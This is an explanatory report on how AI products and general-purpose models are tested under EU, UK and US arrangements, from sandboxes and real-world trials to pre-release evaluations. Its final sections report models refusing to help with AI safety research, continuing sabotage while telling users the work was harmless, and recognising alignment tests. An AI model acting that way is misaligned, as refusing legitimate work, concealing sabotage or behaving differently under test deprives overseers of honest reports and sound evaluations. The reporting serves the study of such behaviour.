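Companies mostly receive services rather than money. In Belgium, TEF-Health's partners sell dataset checks, model evaluation, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and tests for electromagnetic interference. The research centre CETIC charges €1,144 a day for penetration testing, or €858 at the reduced price. Multitel, another centre, charges €1,000 to €1,300 a day to evaluate a model's performance, or €700 to €1,000 at the reduced price. Twenty days of evaluation at Multitel would cost an eligible small company €14,000 to €20,000.

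Companies can get some help with testing for free. *TEF-Health Call #3* (2026), from Health Data Hub, the French public body that gives researchers access to health data, offered small and medium-sized companies a secure workspace with computing power for three years, help with legal procedures and at least part of the cost of access to databases. Companies could also ask for a review of their test plan, including its statistical power, and an analysis with a written report within 60 days. Applicants had to be based and owned in the European Economic Area and to have received no more than €300,000 in state aid over three years. A jury scored them partly on novelty and unmet medical need. Those criteria suit a programme that promotes innovation, but a company with an unoriginal product and a serious safety question might not be chosen.

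The European Court of Auditors found in 2024 that the facilities had been slow to start, but use has grown. agrifoodTEF had negotiated more than 450 services with customers by December 2025. TEF-Health's *Impact*, a running count, lists 158 contracted services for 100 organisations, nearly all small or medium-sized. TEF-Health's budget works out to at least €250,000 per contracted service, but the money also paid for setting up the network, and the project has not finished.

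There is less evidence about the facilities' results. TEF-Health reports that products gain an average of 0.9 readiness levels per service, but these levels measure maturity, not safety. Futurium's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future* reports that a system called AgroWizard measured up to 10,000 trees an hour in agrifoodTEF's tests, compared with a few hundred by hand, but it does not give the system's error rate. A count of products that failed a test, or that providers changed because of one, would be better evidence of what the facilities contribute to safety.

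TEF-Health's five-year funding began in January 2023, so it should run out around the end of 2027. That is before the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices start to apply in August 2028, when many companies will most need the tests. TEF-Health plans to keep operating after the project ends, but the free services are tied to the funding period.

### Whether a facility's report counts

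A company can use a report from one of these facilities as evidence, but the report is not a certificate. TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which reproduces the Commission's answers to common questions, explains that the facilities do not replace certification bodies. LNE, the French national testing laboratory and a partner in three of the networks, advertises that the services can lead to CE marking, the mark by which a manufacturer declares that its product complies with EU law. The services can help a company prepare for CE marking, but the company still has to complete the conformity assessment.

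The provider can put the test report in its technical documentation. If a notified body is involved, it decides how much weight to give the report. A useful report identifies the exact version of the product, describes where the test data came from and gives a result for each pass mark set beforehand. A general statement that the product "performed well in a realistic environment" will not help much on its own.

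ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, and an accreditation body checks whether a laboratory meets it for particular methods. In its answers, the Commission says expertise in this standard is welcome, but it does not require the facilities to be accredited. A provider that needs an accredited result should ask whether the accreditation covers the test it is buying, because a laboratory accredited for electrical safety may not be accredited to measure the sensitivity of an X-ray program.

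| | Provider's own laboratory | Shared EU facility | Accredited laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff and equipment; cheapest for tests repeated every week | Listed daily rates, with discounts or free services for small companies | Usually the full commercial price |
| Independence | None | A separate organisation, though it may also have helped to develop the product | A separate or in-house laboratory that outsiders have checked for competence and impartiality |
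| Secrecy of the test data | Depends on keeping developers away from the data | Good if the facility runs the test itself, poor if it hands over the data | Good if the laboratory has its own data, poor if the client supplies it |

The categories overlap, since both a partner in a shared facility and a manufacturer's own laboratory may hold accreditation. A tester may also be less independent than it looks. Multitel, for example, offers both to improve a company's model and to evaluate it, at the same daily rate. Both services are useful, but a company that buys both should have someone else carry out the final test.

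Keeping the test data secret needs the most care, because the facilities protect customers' data more clearly than their own test data. TEF-Health promises that companies keep control of the datasets they bring and ownership of what they create. The facilities must also provide users with data for testing, and once developers have worked with images from that data, those images are no longer a held-out test set. For a final test, the company should send its program to the facility, which runs it on images the company has never seen and returns only the overall results.

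## Regulatory sandboxes and trials in real use

A final test on secret images can measure which images the X-ray program flags, but not how people respond. A tired radiologist may ignore the flags, or may trust them so much that unflagged images wait until morning. Studying this requires a trial in a working hospital, where the program's misses can delay care for real patients.

The EU's AI Act gives a provider two ways to test a system in real use before placing it on the market. The provider can join a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the work and gives advice, or run the trial itself under the conditions in Article 60. In either case, the Act calls the trial *real-world testing*, which means temporarily using a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check whether it meets the Act's requirements.

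### Through a sandbox, from application to exit report

Every EU member state must have at least one AI sandbox, its own or shared with other states, in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, which the Commission adopted on 10 November 2026, sets common rules for these sandboxes. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page on the regulation, reproduces its recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain its aims. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the December 2025 draft, sets out the procedure article by article. The Commission revised the text before adopting it, so a provider should check the draft's details against the adopted articles.

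The X-ray company can apply alone or with a hospital. Under the draft, its product must not yet be on the market, unless the company is about to modify it substantially. The authority then considers whether the project needs a sandbox and serves the public interest, how much regulators would learn from it, and how innovative, mature and economically viable it is.

Programs that sort X-rays are no longer new, so the company might do badly on innovation. But the final recitals count improved safety performance as a form of innovation, and a rule that limits the wait for missed cases might qualify. The company also has a legal question to bring, because the start date for a program that falls under both annexes is unclear.

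The authority has three months to answer an application, according to *Article 58* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the amended text. A rejected applicant can appeal. Small companies have priority and pay nothing unless the project causes exceptional costs, while larger ones may have to cover what the authority spends on them.

These dates leave some providers very little time. If a state opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to decide on an application, a company that applied at once would get its answer on 2 November 2027. The high-risk requirements for recruitment software and the other uses in Annex III start to apply one month later. A company making a medical device would have nine months before the requirements applied to it.

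After accepting a project, the authority agrees a sandbox plan with the company. The draft requires the plan to give an end date, the objectives, the legal requirements that the project will examine, the safeguards against risk and, where appropriate, a procedure for serious incidents. If the project includes a trial in real use, the plan for that trial becomes part of the sandbox plan. The draft does not mention pass marks, but the company should include them in the plan.

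During the project the authority advises the company and keeps records of the tests, some of which may take place in the shared facilities described in the previous section. A data protection authority takes part if the project uses personal data. A notified body may also take part, as long as this does not compromise its later judgement. This lets the company learn early what evidence that body will expect.

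A sandbox also makes some data easier to use. For certain purposes in the public interest, including public health, a provider may develop and test its system on personal data lawfully collected for another reason. One condition is that the processing must not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people concerned, which the law firm WilmerHale's guide *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) describes as particularly challenging. Under this exception, the X-ray company could therefore use a hospital's old images but could not sort a live queue, because moving an image changes when a patient gets treatment.

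If testing reveals a significant risk that nobody can reduce effectively, the authority can suspend or end the project. The draft also allows suspension if the company breaches the plan or asks to stop and gives good reasons. The authority then has to inform the AI Office.

A company that finishes the project can ask for *written proof*, which lists the activities it carried out successfully and the legal requirements that the authority examined. The authority also writes an *exit report* covering the regulatory questions, any serious incidents and the lessons for similar products. Under the draft, it has two months to do this. The authority can publish the full report only if the company agrees, but it may publish key findings that are not confidential.

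The recitals of the final regulation state explicitly that leaving a sandbox gives a company neither approval to sell its product nor a presumption of conformity. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities should take the two documents "positively" into account and speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent, but the company still has to complete it. Like a test facility's report, the documents will help more if they give a result for each pass mark, so the company should ask the authority to record these results.

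### What the waiver of fines is worth

In other fields, a sandbox often suspends some of the rules. Financial regulators, for example, have let companies try new payment services on real customers without a full licence. EU governments have agreed common principles for sandboxes in every sector. These allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interprets the proposal behind these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

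Nearly all the rules still apply in an AI Act sandbox, but authorities may not impose an administrative fine for breaching the Act on a participant that keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. If the authorities responsible for other laws helped with supervision and gave advice, such a participant is also exempt from administrative fines under those laws.

Genicot, who wrote *From Blueprint to Reality* (2025), a report on how to set up these sandboxes, has argued that the waiver of fines adds little. Most of the Act's duties, and the fines for breaching them, apply only once a provider places its system on the market or puts it into service. A company in a sandbox has not reached that point, so there is little it could be fined for.

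The argument is correct for laboratory work. Article 2 of the Act exempts testing and development before sale, so the Act's rule on accuracy does not apply to a company testing its program on stored X-rays at that stage.

It is mostly right about trials in real use as well, though for a different reason. The exemption in Article 2 does not cover these trials, and the company has duties during them, such as obtaining consent. But those duties belong in the plan, and a company that departs from the plan loses the waiver. The waiver therefore protects the company only when it makes an honest mistake while following the plan. For example, the authority might approve a consent form that the company uses exactly as agreed, but that a court later finds inadequate.

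The waiver could be worth much more under data protection law, which applies as soon as the company handles a patient's X-ray and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As written, the AI Act protects a company from such a fine if it followed a data protection authority's advice in the sandbox. But a court might not uphold that protection, because the Act also leaves those authorities' powers unchanged.

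Genicot's argument also applies poorly to products already on sale. Such products are eligible under the draft if the provider plans a substantial modification, and the version on sale may already be subject to the Act's duties. An authority studying the new version could easily discover a fault in the old one. It is unclear whether the waiver would cover that fault, so the provider should ask before handing over its files.

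A patient injured in a trial can still sue the provider for compensation, whether or not the trial is in a sandbox. For most companies, the advice will be more useful than the waiver. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, accordingly describes the sandbox as a place to examine new and complex legal questions before a product reaches the market.

### Running a trial without a sandbox

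A provider that has no legal question to settle can run its own trial. *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, a copy of the article from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the conditions for such a trial. The copy predates the July amendment, which did not change those conditions.

The provider first writes a plan covering the trial's aims, method, places, people, duration and monitoring, then submits it to the market surveillance authority of the country where the trial will take place. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the trial as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This protects companies from slow officials, but a risky trial can go ahead without review if the authority is understaffed.

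The provider must also register the trial in an EU database under a unique number. Trials for the police and for migration authorities go into a section that the public cannot see.

A trial may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. This limit could matter at a single hospital. If the hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day and one patient in 100 has an untreated collapsed lung, it would need 363 days to collect the 363 urgent cases required by the simplest of the earlier calculations. The larger design of 28 hospitals with 37 cases each would need only 37 days, so the limit mainly affects companies that cannot recruit many sites. The authority can allow a longer trial inside a sandbox. The World Bank found in 2020 that tests in 73 financial sandboxes had lasted between three months and two years, and more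 than two-thirds of them at least a year.

The provider and the hospital must agree in writing who is responsible for what, and both must have suitably qualified people overseeing the trial. People who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability need appropriate protection. The authority can demand information and inspect without warning. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and must either reduce the risk immediately or suspend the trial until it has done so.

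The last condition is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's output. This is simple for a program that ranks job applicants, because the employer can reread the applications before rejecting anyone. It is harder for the X-ray program, because a radiologist can restore the original queue with one click but cannot undo a patient's two-hour wait. The condition makes sense only if someone can intervene before harm is done, so the company has to show that a person is watching the queue and how quickly they can act.

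### Who has to consent

Participants must give informed consent before they take part. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* lists what the provider has to tell them, including the trial's aims, length and registration number, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They may leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data. The provider may go ahead without consent only in law enforcement, if asking for it would make the test impossible, and the trial must then have no negative effect on the people concerned.

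These rules suit a product that affects one person at a time, but a program that reorders a queue affects everyone in it. Suppose a patient refuses to take part and the hospital keeps her X-ray away from the program. She still waits longer if the program moves six other images ahead of hers. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the testing, so it is doubtful whether she counts as one. The company can protect her by ensuring that images from patients who refuse are read no later than they would have been in order of arrival, though this makes the software more complicated and the benefit slightly smaller.

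Requiring consent can also distort the results. Patients who are struggling to breathe may be unable to read a form, and they are more likely to be X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. A trial that includes only patients who were well enough to sign will provide little evidence about those most at risk. Article 61 makes no exception for emergencies. The company should report how many patients it could not ask, and compare the types of machine and the diagnoses in the two groups as far as data protection law allows.

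### The 2026 extension and what Article 60a leaves out

Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III. The European Union's July amendment extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the new rules start to apply. The other laws on trials of these products still apply.

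A separate provision, Article 60a, covers trials of vehicles, aircraft and machinery, which are in Section B. It allows trials only if a member state adopts a framework for them and notifies the Commission before using it. The framework must include the Article 60 safeguards that the amendment lists by letter, which are most of them but not all.

| Safeguard | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|
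| Plan | Authority approves it; silence for 30 days normally counts as approval | Provider and authority must agree it |
| Registration in the EU database | Required | Not required |
| Limit of six months, plus six | Required | Required |
| Informed consent | Required, except for some police trials | Required, with the same exception |
| Oversight by qualified people | Required | Required |
| Output that people can reverse and disregard | Required | Not required |
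| Inspections, incident reports and liability | Required | Required |

Article 60a is arguably stricter about plans, because an authority's silence does not count as agreement. The lack of registration is a drawback, since people who live near a test route may have no public record to consult. It also makes the law slightly inconsistent. Article 60a keeps the duty to obtain consent under Article 61, which requires the provider to give participants a registration number and explain how to reverse the system's decisions, but a Section B trial may have no registration number and no way to reverse decisions.

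A collision cannot be undone, which is presumably why lawmakers dropped the condition that a system's output can be reversed and disregarded. But the second part of that condition suits vehicles well, because a safety driver can disregard the system by taking the wheel. Nothing in Article 60a prevents a state that writes a framework from adding safeguards, so it could require a public register and some means of overriding the system.

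For now, Article 60a may be the only route under the AI Act for trials of Section B products. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/2487, a sandbox can host such a trial only to the extent that the law for the product's sector already includes the Act's high-risk requirements.

### Lessons from clinical and road trials

Medicine has much older rules for trials on people. In the EU, a company that tests a medical device on patients to assess its safety or performance usually runs a *clinical investigation*, with a written plan, informed consent and reports of serious adverse events. Two of the rules go further than the AI Act. An ethics committee must review the study, whereas Article 60 only preserves ethical reviews that other laws require. The company must also have insurance or a similar arrangement to compensate anyone the study injures.

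The medical rules are more flexible about emergencies. If a patient's life is suddenly in danger and nobody can consent in time, doctors may, under strict conditions, include the patient in a study first and ask for consent afterwards. One condition is that the study could benefit that patient directly. The X-ray company would probably have to satisfy both sets of rules. It is unclear whether the medical exception would also satisfy Article 61, so the company could raise this question in a sandbox too.

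AI products can be tested in stages, as driverless cars are in road trials. Developers usually begin with a trained driver behind the wheel, on a few streets and in good weather, then add night driving, rain and faster roads before they remove the driver. Each stage limits the damage an undiscovered fault can do. People outside the car have not consented to the trial, so their protection depends almost entirely on these limits.

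Two accidents in the United States show how safeguards can fail. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was supposed to be watching the road, but investigators found she had been looking at her phone. In October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

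The Uber accident suggests that a company should test its human overseer as well as its product, especially if the overseer's job is mostly waiting. The Cruise case suggests that an authority or an independent committee should have direct access to the logs, so that the decision to stop a trial doesn't depend on the company's own account of events.

### A staged trial for the X-ray program

The following hypothetical trial assumes six hospitals that each take 100 chest X-rays a day, one of which shows an untreated collapsed lung. It lasts 170 days, within the first six-month limit. The formal evidence on sensitivity still comes from the larger held-out test. The trial is meant to show whether the program performs much worse on live images, and how sorting changes what the staff do.

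| Stage | What happens | When to pause or stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent running: six hospitals, 40 days | The program scores every image, but staff do not see the scores | At any hospital, at least 6 misses in the first 20 urgent cases, or at least 9 in the first 40 |
| 2. Supervised sorting: one hospital, 30 days, daytime only | The program sorts the queue while a coordinator watches and can restore arrival order | A patient with a collapsed lung waits an hour longer than in arrival order, or the coordinator fails a drill |
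| 3. Random days: six hospitals, 100 days, day and night | The program sorts the queue on half the days, chosen at random | The same one-hour rule, or an independent committee finds signs of harm |

In the first stage, radiologists read the images in their usual order, so the program cannot delay anyone. Their reports show which urgent cases it missed. A second radiologist should check a sample of images that neither the program nor the first report marked as urgent, because otherwise the trial's count would leave out urgent cases that both missed.

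The numbers in the stopping rule are a compromise between stopping a sound program wrongly and missing a drop in sensitivity. A program with a true sensitivity of 90% has a 2% chance of being stopped wrongly at a given hospital, and about a 13% chance of being stopped at one or more of the six. If its sensitivity at a hospital has fallen to 75%, the rule has a 72% chance of detecting this within 40 cases. If it has fallen to 70%, the chance is 90%. A smaller drop, to 82% for example, will usually go undetected, and detecting it would take a much longer silent stage.

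A stricter rule would cause too many false alarms. Suppose the company stopped whenever the program missed four cases in a batch of 20. A good program would trigger that rule in 13% of batches. With two batches at each of six hospitals, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 82%. After a few false alarms, the staff would start to find reasons to ignore the rule.

In the second stage the program affects patients for the first time. Under the one-hour rule, the team compares each patient's actual wait with the wait they would have had in arrival order, which it can reconstruct from the hospital's time records. A limit on the total wait would not work, because long waits also happen without sorting. For the drills, testers occasionally put an old image of a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue and check whether the coordinator notices and how long it takes. One hospital will have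 perhaps 15 urgent cases in 30 days of daytime work, which is enough to expose a crude fault but too few to estimate any rates.

The company should act on problems before they cause a serious incident in the legal sense, which in a hospital generally means a death or serious harm to someone's health. An extra hour's wait does not count if the patient recovers fully, but it may be the only warning before another patient dies.

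The third stage compares days with and without sorting, as the English trial described at the start of this report did. This stage should include about 600 urgent cases, half of them on days with sorting. If sorting shortens the average wait as much as it did in the Hamburg simulation, a trial of this size should easily detect the improvement.

Harm will be much harder to measure. At a sensitivity of 90%, the program will miss about 30 of the 300 urgent cases on sorted days, and those are the patients it is most likely to delay. Even if none of them waits an hour longer than they would have in arrival order, the zero-failure rule only rules out such delays in more than about one in ten missed patients. The longest waits are far too rare for any affordable trial to measure, but the company can use the trial to check its simulator's predictions against a real queue sorted by the program.

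The committee reviews the results after 50 days and may stop the trial for harm but not for success. Stopping early for success, like repeating a whole test, raises the risk of a lucky pass. If that risk is 2.5% when the company checks only at the end, it rises to about 7% when the company checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first success. Statistical methods can correct this, mostly by requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks, but a company that wants to be able to stop early for success must choose a method before the trial starts.

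The plan also needs a rule for restarting after a pause. If the company retrains the program or changes its cut-off, the new version goes back to silent running.

### Whether sandboxes make products safer

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock in 2024 and chose five technologies for its pilot. One was software from Philips that drafts the summary of a radiology report. The pilot examined problems that existing tests handle badly, such as detecting false statements in text written by a language model and monitoring a product after sale. Its results are mainly lessons about methods, useful to anyone who has to test such software. They do not show whether taking part made the products safer, and five products would be too few to tell.

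Spain started its pilot before the AI Act's requirements applied, and selected 12 high-risk systems in 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), this early experience enabled the Spanish authority, AESIA, to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. Other companies can use the guidelines without joining a sandbox. But the number of guidelines a regulator publishes does not measure how many faults the tests found.

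The best-known statistical evidence comes from finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016. The economists Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche compared companies that entered it with similar companies outside it and with companies that entered later. Entry raised the amount of capital a company attracted over the next two years by about 15%, and its chance of raising any capital by about half. Comparing earlier with later entrants is a sensible way to address the objection that regulators pick companies that would have done well anyway.

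A company that raises more money after joining a sandbox has not necessarily made its product safer. Investors may give it more because it faces less legal uncertainty, or because they take the regulator's interest as a sign of quality. Either could happen without any change to the product. There is also some risk that hospitals will treat participation as a sign of quality and buy a program that the sandbox never approved.

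A study of safety would need different data. Researchers could count the faults each sandbox project found and the changes the provider made as a result, and later compare the products' serious incidents with those of similar products that never entered a sandbox. The EU's rules will produce some of this data, because the draft requires exit reports to record serious incidents, and the authorities must report every year. But companies can refuse to let the authority publish the full exit report, and those with the worst results have the most reason to refuse. The Commission could reduce this problem by giving independent evaluators confidential access to every report. The draft's recitals already allow for an evaluation by an independent body, but do not require one.

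## Testing general-purpose AI models before release

The tests described so far all start from a product's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model can draft a wedding speech, find a fault in a bank's software or summarise an X-ray report, so its developer could never list all its uses, let alone test them. Testers therefore start with a few outcomes that would be disastrous whoever the user was, such as the release of a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, and measure how much the model could contribute to each.

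Most of these tests measure either capabilities or safeguards. A capability test should show the most that a model can do, so testers usually switch off the safeguards and give it good tools and plenty of time. A safeguard test shows how hard it is to get the same help from the version that the public will use. Safety depends on the safeguards mainly when the model has a dangerous capability, because users who bypass them gain little from a model that cannot, for example, write working attack code.

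The developer of a general-purpose model has some reason not to test its capabilities very hard, because a high score at breaking into networks brings extra safeguards, delay and cost. The company behind the X-ray program has the opposite incentive, since a high score lets it sell the product. A low score on a capability test may mean only that the testers gave the model poor tools or clumsy instructions, so a useful report includes how long they tried and what help they provided.

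Many models now work for hours as *agents*, carrying out tasks on their own using other software. Testers have therefore begun to check whether these models take harmful actions that nobody requested.

### One evaluation, from access to report

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which covered four models, including a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that its developer, Anthropic, had not yet released.

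Next the testers gave each model work as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it could sabotage research meant to keep later models safe. Another AI model played the staff and supplied the files and command results. The testers varied the task and how freely the model could act, then searched the transcripts for sabotage.

They found no confirmed case. But two of the models, including the unreleased one, often refused to help with safety research at all, which is a different fault in a research assistant.

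In later tests, UK AISI gave models a work history in which the sabotage had already begun, and compared each model's private reasoning with its answer to the user. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning included discussion of sabotage but its answer presented the work as harmless. For two earlier models, the figure was 5% to 8%. These percentages cover only cases in which a model continued the sabotage, so they do not measure how often sabotage happens.

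The report on the first four models came out in April 2026, about five months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Developers can receive findings earlier and act on them, but a company choosing a model on release day could not have read the full report.

### Agreements and the executive order in the United States

CAISI, the American government's testing centre in the Commerce Department, has agreements with five developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements date from 2024. Officials may evaluate the companies' models before and after release.

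The centre began as the AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator in that position may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the administration or a company it favours.

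President Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models cross it.

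A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. Early access is partly meant to help these partners strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come before the public release, although news reports often describe the period as a review before public release.

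The order rules out using this scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing or "preclearance". Accounts differ on how close the administration came to a compulsory scheme. Before the order, Axios cited reports that officials were considering pre-clearance of new models, which suggests that developers would have needed permission. But Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the draft that the White House shelved in late May as nearly identical to the signed order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences. The draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and it gave the Commerce Secretary no part in the consultations. Neither change would make a compulsory scheme voluntary, so the shelved draft was probably voluntary too.

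### A secret framework that leaves out open models

The White House finished the framework for these reviews by its August deadline but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. Axios' *Scoop* describes some of its contents, citing people who attended or heard about the briefings. A covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because a test result applies only to the version tested.

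There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train a model on published questions and a list of dangerous tasks could help an attacker. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, the testers' qualifications or the criteria for choosing partners. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to governing the technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework by early September.

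The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's role in both helping to set the standard and deciding which models meet it, which leaves no outsider able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for funding. The extra step would take time, but it would separate assessing models from setting the standard while keeping the test contents secret.

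The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Anyone can download an open model and run their own copy. If the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall those copies, and users can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training. The developer of a closed model can repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. Testing before release is therefore more important for open models than for closed ones. The exclusion does little harm while open models remain well below the threshold, but the government would have to test them to know whether they are.

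### Which government tests first

The UK's institute, UK AISI, has tested leading models since 2023, but only with developers' consent. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help establish good practice that could later inform technical standards, and does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared their models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and released it only to a group of American organisations.

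The American position makes some sense. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can also find ways into government networks, and the government wants to close them before more people have access to the model. But a second team of testers often finds faults that the first one missed, and holding the British tests after the American review leaves less time for them before release.

The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. British testers later examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Still, a request with no legal force had put Britain's access to new models in doubt for about two weeks.

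### Duties before release in the EU

The EU is the main Western jurisdiction that requires testing. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks it finds. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply.

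A provider that signs the code's safety chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will judge risk. For each new model, it must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It defines risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and decides beforehand which tiers it will accept. It then tests the model, allows a safety margin, and may release it only if it judges the risks acceptable.

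The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find anyone qualified. The provider sends the AI Office a report with its results and its reasons for proceeding, normally by the time it places the model on the market.

A provider does not need the AI Office to approve its report before releasing a model. The Office can ask for more information, test the model itself and fine the provider, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers make the system stricter than the American one, but the provider still defines its own risk tiers, much as the provider of a high-risk system sets its own pass marks. A company can decline to sign the code of practice, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

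### State laws and the bills in Congress

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not prescribe any test or pass mark, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework.

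*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, gives an "evidence dilemma" as the reason for the law. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law will require published safety frameworks from 1 January 2027 and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Illinois law takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can show whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not necessarily whether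 those tests were good.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

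| Arrangement | Developer's duty before release | Government's power over release |
|---|---|---|
| US agreements and executive order | None; access is voluntary | None under the order |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; access is voluntary | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Test the model, judge the risks and report to the AI Office | No approval needed; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
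| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and a summary of risk assessments | No approval needed; fines for breaches |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Obtain approval | Could refuse approval |

China already requires approval for public services built on these models, as described earlier, but its tests deal mainly with the content of answers.

### When a model recognises the test

A car or an X-ray program can do better in a test than in use because the test is too easy. A general-purpose model can also do better because it behaves differently when the situation looks like a test. The cues may be small, such as an invented company name, a folder with no old files, or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave.

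Some models now recognize tests almost routinely. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, when tested, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own tests of Mythos 5.2, counting only cases where the model's belief that it was being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Investigators looked for signs of this in the model's internal activity and found them in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for publishing little or nothing on how those choices changed. The criticism is fair,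 because a model that adds a polite remark about being tested is less of a concern than one that abandons a theft because it suspects a test.

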